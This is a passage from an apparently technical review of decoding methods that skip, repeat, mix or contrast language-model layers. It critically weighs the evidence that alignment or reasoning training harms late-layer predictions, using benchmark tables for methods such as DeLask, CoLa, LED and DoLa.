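Li and colleagues tested whether driftance identifies harmful layers by skipping layers in the upper half of LLaMA3-8B and measuring accuracy on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). Removing layers with strongly negative driftance tended to raise accuracy, but removing the final layer lowered it, even though that layer's driftance was also negative. The researchers attribute this to the output head, which was trained only on the final layer's vectors.

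This fits poorly with the Qwen team's view that the damage happens in the final layers. Both findings can be true, because Confident Decoding skips the last layer only when an earlier readout is more confident, whereas this test removed the layer for every token. But if alignment training did its harm mainly in the last layer or two, DeLask could not repair it, because it never changes those layers.

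A reversal can also be a correction rather than an error. If a model first predicts a very common word and then refines that prediction, as Gupta and colleagues observed, the common word's probability rises and then falls, which can produce a negative cosine. Driftance has the same weakness as entropy here, because it shows that the prediction changed but not whether it improved.

### How solid the DeLask results are

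On LLaMA3-8B, DeLask raised the TruthfulQA MC1 score from 39.72 to 41.74. In this test, the model has to give the one true answer a higher probability than several false ones, which are often popular misconceptions. GSM8K rose from 54.89 to 55.42 and MMLU from 65.25 to 65.43. On the older LLaMA2-7B, most scores rose by similar amounts, but MMLU fell from 45.54 to 45.47.

The GSM8K gain is 7 of 1,319 problems. The standard error of a single score on this test is about 1.4 points, so a 0.5-point difference is very weak evidence of improvement. The gain on MC1 is larger, about 16 of 817 questions, but the paper's test of different β values casts doubt on it. The table adds the range of α that each β allows for driftance values between −1 and −0.15.

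| β | Possible α | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | – | 39.72 | 57.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.4750–0.4963 | 39.92 | 56.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.4875–0.4981 | 41.14 | 57.63 |
| 0.01 | 0.4975–0.4996 | 41.74 | 58.76 |
| 0.005 | 0.4988–0.4998 | 40.37 | 58.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.4998–0.5000 | 41.12 | 56.62 |

The formula is supposed to weaken a layer more when its driftance is worse, but at these values of β it hardly does so, and the method is nearly a fixed average of two vectors. Going from β = 0.01 to 0.005 changes α by about 0.001 at most, yet MC1 drops by 1.4 points. Such tiny changes may have larger effects by pushing a later layer across the threshold τ, but those effects would be close to random. If practically identical settings differ by 1.4 points, a gain of 2.0 points for the best of them is weak evidence.

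The headline scores use the best τ, β and starting layer, which the team appears to have picked on the same benchmarks it reports. With other thresholds, the MC1 gain was between 0.2 and 1.2 points. On MC2, which measures the total probability given to true answers, two of the five β values and one of the five thresholds did worse than ordinary decoding.

The paper also contradicts itself in two places. One sentence says that a larger α means relying more on the earlier layer, while the formula weights the current layer by α. A later sentence agrees with the formula, and with α near 0.5 the difference hardly matters. More seriously, the baseline for MC1 is 39.72 in the main results but 27.72 in the comparison of thresholds. The lower number may be a typing error or come from another version of the model, but if it were the correct baseline, the gain would be 14 points instead of 2.

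The most convincing result is that halving updates early in the model clearly damages arithmetic. The GSM8K score fell to 37.24 when DeLask started at layer 4 instead of layer 16, and to 45.31 when it started at layer 8. Starting at layers 16, 20 or 24 gave scores within a point of each other and of ordinary decoding. Weakening some updates in the upper half therefore seems mostly harmless, but the paper claims more than that.

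The relevance of these results to alignment depends on whether the model was aligned or a base model. Li and colleagues write only "LLaMA3-8B" and never "Instruct", Meta's label for the aligned version, which suggests the base model. The scores are ambiguous. In *Dr.LLM*, Heakl, Gubri and colleagues (2025) measured 73.2 on GSM8K and 36.9 on MC1 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama Instruct model. DeLask's unmodified model scored far lower on GSM8K, as one would expect of a base model, but higher on MC1. Different prompts could explain either gap. The experiment therefore can't support the claim that alignment training damages late layers, and it may be weak evidence against it.

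### Choosing layers for each question

DeLask chooses layers using only the model's internal signals. Other methods choose the layers that lead to correct answers, and their gains appear much larger. Whether those gains are usable depends on which questions' answers the method uses to make that choice.

*Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2025) introduces CoLa, a method that edits a trained model's normal layer order by skipping or repeating blocks of up to four layers. For each question, CoLa makes 200 tries. Each try runs an edited model on the question, compares the output with the correct answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match. A tree search selects the next edit by its average reward, plus a bonus for edits rarely tried and minus a penalty for long paths.

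The researchers found a correct path for more than 60% of the questions that the ordinary model got wrong. But the search needs to know the correct answer to each question, so a user could not obtain this accuracy. The table illustrates the problem with accuracy scores on 500 questions each from ARC-Easy, which is multiple-choice, and the easiest level of DART-Math, which has open answers. OLMoE is a small mixture-of-experts model.

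| Model | ARC-Easy, ordinary | ARC-Easy, searched | DART-Math 1, ordinary | DART-Math 1, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-3B base | 27.8 | 95.8 | 7.0 | 63.6 |
| LLaMA-3-3B instruct | 39.8 | 95.8 | 13.0 | 81.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B base | 45.6 | 95.8 | 13.4 | 79.8 |
| LLaMA-3-8B instruct | 76.0 | 95.8 | 10.0 | 84.2 |
| OLMoE base | 24.8 | 95.8 | 12.6 | 57.6 |
| OLMoE instruct | 53.2 | 95.8 | 14.8 | 63.8 |

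Six models of very different ability, including two that began near random guessing, end up with exactly the same score on ARC-Easy. With four options, ten independent guesses include the right one 94% of the time. Edited paths are not independent guesses, but the search has 200 of them. Štefánik and colleagues call choosing paths in hindsight a multiple-comparisons trap. In their own search on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles, reordering the answer options made two thirds of the seemingly correct paths fail.

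Guessing explains less on DART-Math, where a random number is almost never right. The fair comparison there would be pass@200, the share of problems for which at least one of 200 ordinary samples is correct, but CoLa's scores are compared only with those of single answers.

In the CoLa experiments, successful paths were generally shorter in base models than in instruct models, and the researchers suggest that instruction tuning makes more layers relevant. If alignment training mainly added harmful updates, one would expect shorter paths in the instruct models.

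Heakl and colleagues argue that needing the answer at test time makes a method impractical, and they propose Dr.LLM instead. They run the search in advance, on training questions, and keep 4,000 paths that were at least as accurate as the normal one. About 30% of these correct an error, and the rest only use fewer layers. They then train a small network, called a router, for every layer. The router takes averaged vectors from the prompt as input, and its output sets whether that layer runs once, twice or not at all for the whole question. The model's weights stay fixed, and the routers don't need the answer at test time.

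The gains are much smaller without access to the answers. On new questions from ARC and DART-Math, the two sources of the training paths, accuracy rose by 0 to 4.0 points across six models. On eight other benchmarks, it fell by an average of 0.85 points. The largest gain, from 11.8 to 15.8 on DART-Math, was in a base model, so it can't have come from repairing alignment damage. On difficult maths problems, the routers often ran the late layers twice and tended to skip the middle layers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that late layers interfere with reasoning.

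*Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), the CoLa researchers' follow-up a year later with nearly the same title, takes a similar approach. Its method, PoLar, uses one small network to predict the whole path from the question before the model runs. This network is also trained on answer-checked paths and doesn't use answers at test time. For LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct on the five levels of DART-Math, searching for paths with access to the answers improved accuracy by 40 points on average. Without the answers, the predictor's best guess improved it by about 2.3 points over ordinary decoding, from 33.0 to 35.2. The two experiments use different baselines, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that more than nine tenths of the apparent gain depends on knowing the answer.

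The same paper retested Dr.LLM on DART-Math and found no gain on the easiest level and losses of 3 to 8 points on the others. Three methods designed mainly to save computation did much worse. On the easiest level, ShortGPT (which prunes layers permanently) scored 16.3, MindSkip 14.2 and FlexiDepth 2.1, against 51.1 for the ordinary model. PoLar's developers ran these tests on competing methods, so the results deserve some caution.

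### Choosing layers for each task

In *TELL-TALE*, Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025) choose one set of layers to remove for a whole task. Their method, TALE, removes a layer by setting its update to zero. It tests the removal of each layer in turn on 500 to 1,500 labelled examples and permanently drops the layer whose removal gives the highest accuracy. It then repeats this with the smaller model until accuracy falls too far below the original. The labelled examples are separate from the final test questions. A user with a few hundred labelled examples could run the same search on an 8-billion-parameter model in one to two hours on a single high-end processor.

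Skipping a single layer raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K-Hard, a selection of harder word problems, from 39% to 59%. On ARC-Challenge, the same model gained only 1.6 points. All the language models tested were instruct versions, so the results don't establish whether the maths gain is recovery from alignment damage.

The location of the layers is evidence against this. The single layer in Llama was layer 3 of 32. In Mistral 7B the layers whose removal helped with maths were 6 and 22, and in Lucie 7B it was layer 12. Removing later layers helped more with tasks that depend on knowledge or common sense. This pattern is nearly the reverse of what the late-perturbation account predicts. Naim and colleagues also trained a transformer from scratch on a single task, learning linear functions from examples in the prompt, and found that some of its layers lowered accuracy, so harmful layers can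 arise without any alignment training.

It is less clear what dropping layer 3 repairs. With a baseline of 39%, some of the wrong answers could be simple failures, such as stopping too early or giving the answer in the wrong form, and removing a layer could fix those without improving the reasoning. Worked examples in the prompt should fix them too, but when the team added examples for Llama and Lucie, the reduced models still did better in nearly all settings. Fixing simple failures is therefore probably not the whole explanation.

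### Independent tests

Sikdar (2026), in *A rigor-matched audit of periodic-step layer skipping for efficient LLM inference*, compared four layer-skipping methods, which are meant to speed up inference, on two small Qwen2.5 models. On GSM8K, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 41.3% of the problems with ordinary decoding but 0.3% (1 of 300) with LayerRoute, which trains a gate for every layer. The wrong answers under LayerRoute were still grammatical and coherent. With LayerDrop, which trains the model to tolerate missing layers and then removes a fixed set, the model solved 6.0%.

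ConfLayers scored 7.7%, but the audit treats it as a plain early-exit method, while its developers present it as self-speculative decoding. In self-speculative decoding, a shortened model drafts several tokens and the full model checks them, so mistakes in the draft should not reach the output. SWIFT, also in the audit, works this way, so its scores should differ from those of ordinary decoding only by chance. Yet it scored 30.7% against 41.3% for ordinary decoding, and 30.3% against 18.0% on the 0.5-billion-parameter model. Something other than layer skipping must therefore move these scores by 10 points or more, possibly the small samples (100 problems, three runs each) or differences in the code. LayerRoute's collapse is too large to explain this way, and Sikdar had little reason to exaggerate it, since he developed LayerRoute.

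In a broader test, Štefánik and colleagues ran seven post-trained models with 7 to 31 billion parameters on 980 MMLU questions. The models had to write out the correct option immediately, without reasoning first. Average accuracy was 66.0% for the ordinary pass, 66.0% for PoLar, 62.3% for Dr.LLM and 44.5% for MindSkip. PoLar and Dr.LLM showed no average gain even though they had received new training on MMLU questions for this comparison. PoLar matched the ordinary pass because it had mostly learned to leave it unchanged.

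Their own method uses ten solved examples from the same subject to search for a path, and scores each path by the probability it gives to the correct answers. When the best path was used on every question, accuracy rose for two of the seven models and fell for five, in one case by 13 points. The researchers then used the path's answer only when the model was more confident in it than in its ordinary answer by some margin. This raised accuracy by 1.4 points on average. Most of the gain came from one model, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model made for step-by-step reasoning, which does badly when it has to answer immediately.

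The same model did much better on ARC-AGI, where paths fitted to each puzzle's two or three examples raised its accuracy from 27% to 43%. With reasoning in words, it reached 35% at best. Choosing layers can evidently help in special cases, but the vast majority of useful paths repeated a short block of early or middle layers rather than avoiding the last layers.

Each repeated layer adds time to every token. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, repeated a block of nine layers in Qwen3-8B, which increased the compute per token by about 25%. They chose the block using reasoning texts separate from the benchmarks. GSM8K rose from 89.4% to 91.4% and MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 76.0% to 76.6%, but neither gain was statistically significant. Qwen3-14B, which takes about 1.3 times as long as the looped model, did significantly better on MATH-500. They also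 noticed that many loops seemed to improve predictions only by making an overconfident model less certain, so they adjusted the temperature before comparing blocks.

Štefánik and colleagues also tracked when the benefit of choosing layers appears during training. In OLMo-3, an open model with published intermediate versions, a vote among several fitted paths added about 5 points a quarter of the way through pretraining and 6 points at the end. The gain disappeared after the first stage of post-training. Paths that would have corrected errors still existed, but the model had become so confident in its usual answers that its confidence no longer helped to identify those paths. If alignment training created the damage that skipping repairs, the gain should have appeared at this stage.

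## Mixing the predictions of several layers

Mixing methods can add the readouts of several layers, which gives the last layer less weight, or subtract an earlier readout from the last one, which strengthens whatever the late layers contributed. Both leave the forward pass and the KV cache unchanged, as Confident Decoding does.

### Why raising the temperature stops working

*Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues, 2026) introduced Latent Exploration Decoding (LED), which adds readouts. LED addresses a problem that comes from reasoning RL rather than preference training.

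Users who can check answers, for instance by running a program against tests, often sample many solutions and keep one that works. They care about pass@n, which depends on variety because repeating a wrong solution doesn't help. The usual way to get variety is to raise the temperature, which flattens the distribution before sampling.

Tan and colleagues measured accuracy at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, with up to 16 samples per problem. Higher temperatures helped two older reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They did nothing, or did harm, for Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL and the "Thinking" versions of Qwen3. Qwen3-4B-Instruct still benefited, but Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which had received additional reasoning RL, got worse. The researchers call this exploration collapse. (Their summary statistic, a fitted slope, averages over pass@1 to pass@16, so it understates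 any benefit that appears only with many samples.)

They blame the way that GRPO, a common algorithm for reasoning RL, assigns credit. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and computes an advantage for each answer:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then raises the probability of tokens in the correct answers and lowers that of tokens in the wrong ones. Most tokens affect only the wording, and the updates to them roughly cancel out. At a token that decides between two approaches, where variety would be useful, the updates all favor the same option, so probability concentrates on it.

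The researchers offer this as an intuition and do not prove it. QwQ-32B also went through reinforcement learning but did not collapse, which they attribute to lighter post-training. So the amount of reasoning RL, or how it is done, seems to matter.

In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the last layer typically gives its top token more than 90% of the probability and its top two more than 99%. A higher temperature helps little, because it keeps the ranking of the tokens and raises the probability of all the unlikely ones, sensible or not. Predictions read from intermediate layers are much less certain, and their entropy drops sharply only in the final layers. LED uses these intermediate predictions to decide which alternatives should get more probability.

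### How LED builds its mixture

For each token, LED works as follows:

1. Take the k most probable tokens at the last layer as candidates, and look up the probability that each of the last d layers gives them. All other tokens are out. The main experiments use k = 8 and d = 8.
2. Start with the last layer's probabilities and add those of earlier layers one at a time, moving backwards. After each addition, rescale the candidates' totals to sum to 1. This produces d mixtures: the last layer alone, the last two layers, the last three, and so on.
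3. Select the mixture with the highest entropy.
4. Let p be the last layer's probability for its top token. With probability 1 − p, sample the next token from the selected mixture. Otherwise, sample it from the last layer's candidates.
5. Do this only in the thinking phase, when the model writes out its reasoning. Use ordinary sampling for the final answer.

Suppose the last layer gives three candidates probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the layer before it gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, with the remaining 0.2 on other tokens. The sums are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, which rescale to 0.50, 0.39 and 0.11. Entropy rises from 0.90 to 0.96 nats, so LED selects the mixture.

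The last layer's top probability is 0.6, so LED samples from the mixture 40% of the time. Over many draws, the candidates appear with frequencies of about 0.56, 0.34 and 0.10 instead of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This change is small, and it is even smaller for most tokens because the model is usually more confident. When the top token has a probability of 0.95, for example, LED samples from the mixture only 5% of the time.

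Layers further back have little influence, since they put little probability on the candidates. If a third layer gave them 0.05, 0.10 and 0.02, the mixture would move only to 0.48, 0.41 and 0.11. Rescaling each layer's probabilities to sum to 1 *before* adding them would give that layer the same weight as the last one, and the second candidate would overtake the first.

Tan and colleagues tested this variant and several others on Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The table gives averages over six benchmarks.

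| Setting | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 78.20 | 89.19 | 12,269 |
| LED | 79.32 | 89.86 | 12,277 |
| LED in the final answer too | 78.74 | 89.89 | 12,446 |
| Final normalisation applied to earlier layers | 77.97 | 90.65 | 12,510 |
| Each layer rescaled before adding | 77.92 | 88.45 | 13,070 |
| Mixture used for every thinking token | 64.63 | 83.24 | 16,350 |

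Using the mixture for every thinking token lowers the score by almost 15 points, so most tokens are better predicted from the last layer alone. When the mixture wasn't restricted to the last layer's candidates, most generations looped until they hit the length limit, and the researchers stopped the test.

By default, LED multiplies intermediate vectors by the output head's linear map but skips the normalisation applied to the last layer's vector. When normalisation is included, pass@1 falls slightly below ordinary sampling, although pass@16 improves. Skipping normalisation changes the scale of the scores, and scores on too small a scale produce a flat distribution whatever the layer predicts. Some of the uncertainty that LED uses may therefore come from the missing normalisation rather than from alternatives that the intermediate layers predict.

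### How large the gains are

The full test covered five models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond, LiveCodeBench and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. Each model answered every question 16 times. Pass@1 is the average accuracy over those runs.

| Model | Pass@1, ordinary | Pass@1, LED | Pass@16, ordinary | Pass@16, LED |
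|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78.20 | 79.32 | 89.19 | 89.86 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 70.21 | 70.84 | 86.23 | 86.72 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 83.65 | 83.92 | 90.87 | 92.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 51.10 | 51.65 | 77.35 | 79.99 |
| QwQ-32B | 77.65 | 78.14 | 90.14 | 89.87 |

The mean gain is 0.61 points in pass@1 and 1.03 in pass@16. Pass@1 rose for all five models, which is mildly encouraging, but the increases are small and a few AIME problems account for much of them. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, more than half of the 1.12-point gain comes from 20 additional correct answers out of 960 on the two AIME sets.

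The pass@16 gain is less reliable. Each AIME problem counts for 3.3 points on its benchmark and 0.56 points in a model's six-benchmark average. Across the five models, LED solved eight more AIME 2025 problems than ordinary sampling, and these account for 0.89 points of the 1.03-point average gain. Six of the eight come from the DeepSeek model, whose average pass@16 on the other five benchmarks fell. MiMo's whole gain comes from a single problem. LED was meant to improve pass@16 in particular, and these results largely fail to show that it does.

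LED slows generation only slightly. In Tan and colleagues' timings with batches of four, it adds about 1% to the time per token with 8,000 tokens of context and 4% with 16,000. With 128 requests at once, throughput drops to 92% of normal, which fits the expectation that extra readouts slow generation more under heavy load.

LED may be more useful during training. GRPO trains a model on answers the model samples, called rollouts, and a group of answers that all get the same reward provides no training signal. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on about 750 maths problems, once with ordinary rollouts and once with LED rollouts, and tested both models on another 750.

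| Decoding at test time | Untrained | Trained with ordinary rollouts | Trained with LED rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.25 | 41.99 | 43.10 |
| LED | 32.60 | 43.66 | 45.44 |

With ordinary decoding at test time, training on LED rollouts adds 1.1 points, or about eight problems, which could easily be luck if each figure comes from one training run. GRPO's update formula assumes that the model being trained produced the rollouts by ordinary sampling, but LED samples from a slightly different distribution. The mismatch is probably small because LED rarely departs from the last layer, and it did not stop the model from improving.

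### Seeking high entropy or low entropy

LED and Confident Decoding, the method from *Deeper is Not Always Better*, use the same near-final layers, but Confident Decoding selects for low entropy to find the best single token, while LED selects for high entropy to make several attempts differ.

Confident Decoding and LED give different results on the example used earlier to explain Confident Decoding. The last layer gave tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the second-to-last layer gave 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10. Confident Decoding moves back a layer and emits B. LED mixes the two distributions to get 0.35, 0.50 and 0.15. The entropy of this mixture (1.00) is below the last layer's (1.03), so LED keeps the last layer's prediction. In the LED example above, the earlier layer's prediction is less certain than the last layer's, so LED mixes it in and Confident Decoding does not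 use it.

The different goals explain part of this, but the two papers also disagree about how models behave. Tan and colleagues found that entropy is normally lowest at the last layer. If that held for every token, Confident Decoding would always use the last layer, but the finding is an average and individual tokens can deviate from it. In QwQ-32B, entropy even rises at the last layer, the pattern Confident Decoding needs. The Qwen team also tested newer models, and LED's unnormalised readouts may exaggerate the entropy of earlier layers. Someone would have to run both methods on the same models to settle this.

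The two also differ on how training harms the last layers. According to the Qwen team, alignment training makes these layers prefer the wrong token, whereas according to the LED paper, reasoning RL makes them overconfident in a token that may well be the best one. Gains from LED are therefore not evidence that preference training makes the last layers' predictions worse.

### Subtracting an earlier layer

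Layer-contrastive decoding assumes that late layers add something valuable and tries to amplify it. *DoLa* introduced the method to make models more factual. When a model is asked for the capital of Washington state, for example, "Seattle" is plausible at every layer, while "Olympia" becomes probable only in the higher layers. This increase in probability suggests that the model has learned the answer.

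For each token, DoLa compares the last layer's readout, q_N, with those of a set of earlier layers. It picks the layer M whose readout differs most from the last, as measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of distance between two distributions. Each token x then gets the score

F(x) = log q_N(x) − log q_M(x)

and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Say the last layer gives "Seattle" 0.45 and "Olympia" 0.40, while layer M gives them 0.50 and 0.05. The ratios are 0.9 and 8, so after the softmax "Olympia" has about 90%.

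Ratios are unreliable for rare tokens. A nonsense word whose probability grew from 0.00001 to 0.001 would have a ratio of 100 and easily rank first. DoLa therefore excludes every token whose last-layer probability is below a tenth of the top token's. But when the top token's probability is above about 91%, no other token can pass this cut-off, so DoLa cannot change the outcome. Recent reasoning models often give the top token a probability that high in their last layers, so DoLa has little effect on them.

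The evidence that factual knowledge emerges in late layers came from LLaMA-7B, a base model with 32 layers. When it named the first Nigerian winner of the Nobel Prize and the year, its predictions for the name and the date kept changing until the last few layers, while those for function words and words copied from the question had settled by the middle layers. This is unfavorable for Confident Decoding, because the tokens that carry the facts still need the late layers. However, this result from a base model does not rule out damage in the late layers of aligned models.

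On TruthfulQA, DoLa raised the combined score for truthful and informative answers by 12 to 17 points across four LLaMA sizes. In the 33-billion-parameter model, however, the share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, and the combined score rose because the model declined to answer far less often (8% instead of 38%). In the multiple-choice version, MC2 rose by 13 to 23 points, but MC1 improved by less than a point in two models and fell in a third. Much of the MC2 gain may come from rescaling, because MC2, unlike MC1, depends on the size of the probabilities, and subtraction rescales all of them.

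Reasoning improved less. GSM8K accuracy fell from 10.8% to 10.5% in the smallest model and rose from 51.2% to 54.0% in the largest. The developers also added a penalty for repetition, because DoLa sometimes repeated earlier sentences in long chains of reasoning.

Later results are mixed. In Tan and colleagues' comparison, DoLa's pass@1 of 84.04 on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking was slightly better than LED's, but on QwQ-32B DoLa lowered the score by 5 points. For errors that a model makes with high confidence, *The Alignment Paradox* found almost no benefit in any of 24 layer-contrastive settings.

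### Deciding when to subtract

Two methods from 2025 adapt the contrast to reasoning. In *ALW*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that noise from shallow layers accumulates during reasoning and makes predictions unstable, and that an adaptive contrast between layers can separate this noise from the useful signal in deep layers. They report a 48% improvement on GSM8K with LLaMA-7B. This must be a relative gain, because the same model solved about 11% of the problems in DoLa's tests, and 48 more points would lift it above LLaMA-65B. A 48% relative gain would bring it to roughly 16%. They also report a gain of 5.2 points for LLaMA-65B on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

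Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation*, suspected that DoLa does harm by intervening at every token. For instance, the first sentence of a maths solution often only needs to restate the question, but in one of their examples DoLa made the model start calculating immediately. Their method, ActLCD, trains a small policy to decide at each token whether to contrast layers. They labelled the tokens of example texts by whether contrast was needed, then used those labels to train the policy with reinforcement learning. The policy loses 5 points for missing a needed contrast and 1 for applying an unnecessary one. It gains 1 point for correctly applying contrast and 2 for correctly leaving a token alone.

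The table shows their GSM8K results for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| Model | Greedy decoding | DoLa | ActLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 56.02 | 56.18 | 63.23 |
| GLM-4 | 60.12 | 57.01 | 64.06 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 53.15 | 51.10 | 58.98 |
| Gemma 2 | 82.11 | 81.20 | 83.32 |

In these models, the contrast adds between 1 and 7 points in maths when applied selectively, but is useless or harmful when applied to every token. LED's ablation gave a similar result, as mixing at every thinking token was disastrous, while mixing at a few was harmless or slightly helpful. The choice of tokens seems to matter at least as much as the choice of layers.

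Unlike LED and Confident Decoding, ActLCD needs labelled data and a trained policy before it can be used. Its gains are hard to reconcile with the idea that late layers spoil reasoning, because subtracting an earlier layer's prediction amplifies the later layers' changes. If those changes were mostly harmful at the selected tokens, accuracy should have fallen.

### Response homogenisation and the limits of last-layer sampling

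Loss of variety also occurs outside reasoning RL. Chat models often give the same answer repeatedly, which researchers call response homogenisation. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten short answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions and grouped answers with similar wording. All ten answers fell into one group for 28.5% of the questions with the aligned Qwen3-14B, compared with 1% with the base model.

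Repeating an answer is a problem when the answer is wrong, because drawing more samples will not reveal the error. But repetition can also be fine. The model answered ten times that watermelon seeds pass harmlessly through the body if you eat them, which is true.

Liu then changed the sampling settings at the last layer to see whether variety would return.

| Sampling setting | Questions with a single group of answers |
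|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0 | 28.5% |
| Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 | 30.0% |
| Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.9 | 33.5% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 30.0% |

Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of p. None of the changes undid the homogenisation, and Liu concludes that it is a property of the learned distribution that changing the decoding method cannot reverse. But all three changes make sampling more restrictive, so they would not be expected to add variety. A separate, more informative test, with 50 questions and five samples each, raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5. This reduced the share of single-group questions from 62% to 38%, so less restrictive sampling helps, but a large part of the effect remains.

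The measured size of the effect depends heavily on answer length and on the model. Liu's main test cut answers off at 40 tokens. On 50 questions, the single-group share was 32% at that length but 8% at 200 tokens, partly because longer answers have more room to differ in wording. The share was 28.5% for Qwen3-14B, 5.5% for a small Llama 3.2 and 1% for Mistral 7B.

Liu compared three versions of a Mistral model to find which training stage causes the collapse. The share was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after supervised tuning and 4% after DPO. Liu attributes the collapse to DPO, but the average number of groups fell by about the same amount at each stage, from 9.28 to 8.63 to 8.01, so supervised tuning evidently contributes too. In a Llama-based model trained with a different recipe, Tulu 3, the share was only 0.5% even after DPO and reinforcement learning.

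*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) offers an explanation for why sampling settings have so little influence. The paper measures the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token, which can be read as the number of plausible next tokens. For example, an entropy of 1.39 nats corresponds to four equally likely options. Alignment training cut the branching factor 2 to 5 times overall, and sometimes from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. When there is barely more than one plausible token, the decoder's method of choosing makes little difference.

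Yang and colleagues also found that a base model's branching factor drops similarly if its answer begins with a phrase typical of an assistant, such as "Sure". They suspect that alignment training mostly steers a model onto narrow paths that the base model already had. If so, part of the lost variety is due to the text written so far, which influences every layer. Partway through such an answer, an intermediate layer's predictions might be just as narrow as the last layer's, and mixing them would do little unless it changed the opening words.

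LED's results don't settle this, because Tan and colleagues measured correct solutions to maths, science and programming problems, not the variety of short factual answers. By default, LED also turns off once the thinking phase ends, so it would do nothing in a chat model that answers without thinking first. A direct test would sample answers to Liu's questions from a mixture of layers and count the groups again, starting with the first few tokens of each answer.

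## Whether the last layers spoil predictions, and whether alignment training is the reason

Confident Decoding can only help if the last layers sometimes replace a better prediction with a worse one. The Qwen team also claims that alignment training causes this. The last layers might instead spoil some predictions from pretraining onwards. Skipping them could still help in that case, but it would not undo alignment, and there would be no particular reason to expect heavily aligned models to benefit more.

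### Prompts on which the middle layers beat the last

The clearest case of late damage comes from *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023), which gave models text-classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, with up to 40 worked examples in the prompt. In some prompts, every example was mislabelled in a consistent way, for example with all positive sentences labelled "negative". The paper then measured how often the raw readout after each layer favoured the true label.

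In the early layers, accuracy was nearly the same with correct and wrong examples. Past a certain depth, it kept rising with correct examples but fell with wrong ones. In GPT-J, a base model with 28 layers, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. The table compares results from the full model with results read out at an earlier layer, averaged over 14 datasets.

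| Model | Earlier readout | Wrong labels, full model | Wrong labels, earlier readout | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, earlier readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | layer 30 of 48 | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | layer 16 of 28 | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | layer 32 of 44 | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J's ten-point gain clearly exceeds the noise. But the same pattern appeared in eight other models. In Llama2-7B, the readout after layer 19 beat the full model on all 14 datasets when the labels were wrong.

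Halawi and colleagues traced the effect to attention heads in the later layers that attend to the examples and copy their labels. Switching off only the late attention in GPT-J raised accuracy to 47.6%, while switching off only the late feed-forward parts left it at 38.0%. Removing five heads reduced the gap between correct and incorrect prompts by 39%.

It is debatable whether this counts as damage, because the late layers are following the prompt, as a user who deliberately defines unusual labels would want. The result also provides little evidence about the last two or three layers. GPT-J's problem starts about halfway through its layers, so a decoder that steps back from layer 28 to layer 27 would leave most of the copying in place. The accuracy measure also overstates how well a decoder would do with the early readouts. It compares each label's probability with that label's own median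 over the dataset, which removes any constant bias in the readout, but a decoder choosing among all tokens has no such correction.

The researchers also tested instruction-tuned versions of the three models in the table, and tuning made no apparent difference. This kind of late damage already exists in the base models, so instruction tuning did not create it.

### Wrong answers that late layers correct

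Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, found late layers doing the opposite in 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The main test consists of 278 pairs of short contexts. The two contexts in a pair differ only in something like a negation, which reverses the right answer. At each layer j, Deng takes the difference between the scores of the two candidate answers in context A, does the same in context B, and subtracts:

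D(j) = [s_A(first) − s_A(second)] − [s_B(first) − s_B(second)]

The subtraction cancels any constant advantage one word has. Suppose the first answer is right in context A and the second in context B. If the differences at the last layer are 3 in A and −2 in B, D is 5 and the model distinguishes the contexts correctly. If they are 0.5 and 1.5 at some middle layer, D is −1, which is the wrong sign. Deng calls D's largest drop below zero between 25% and 90% of the model's depth the wrong-dip.

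Since readouts can mislead, Deng also moved middle-layer vectors into a neutral prompt and let the model continue from there. The transplanted vectors pushed the model towards the wrong word, which confirms that the lean is not only a product of the output head. But the effect was much smaller for Llama, where the raw readout gave a dip of 0.72 and the transplant gave 0.023, about a thirtieth of that. It is therefore risky to infer from raw readouts what a middle layer "would have answered", as advocates of layer skipping do.

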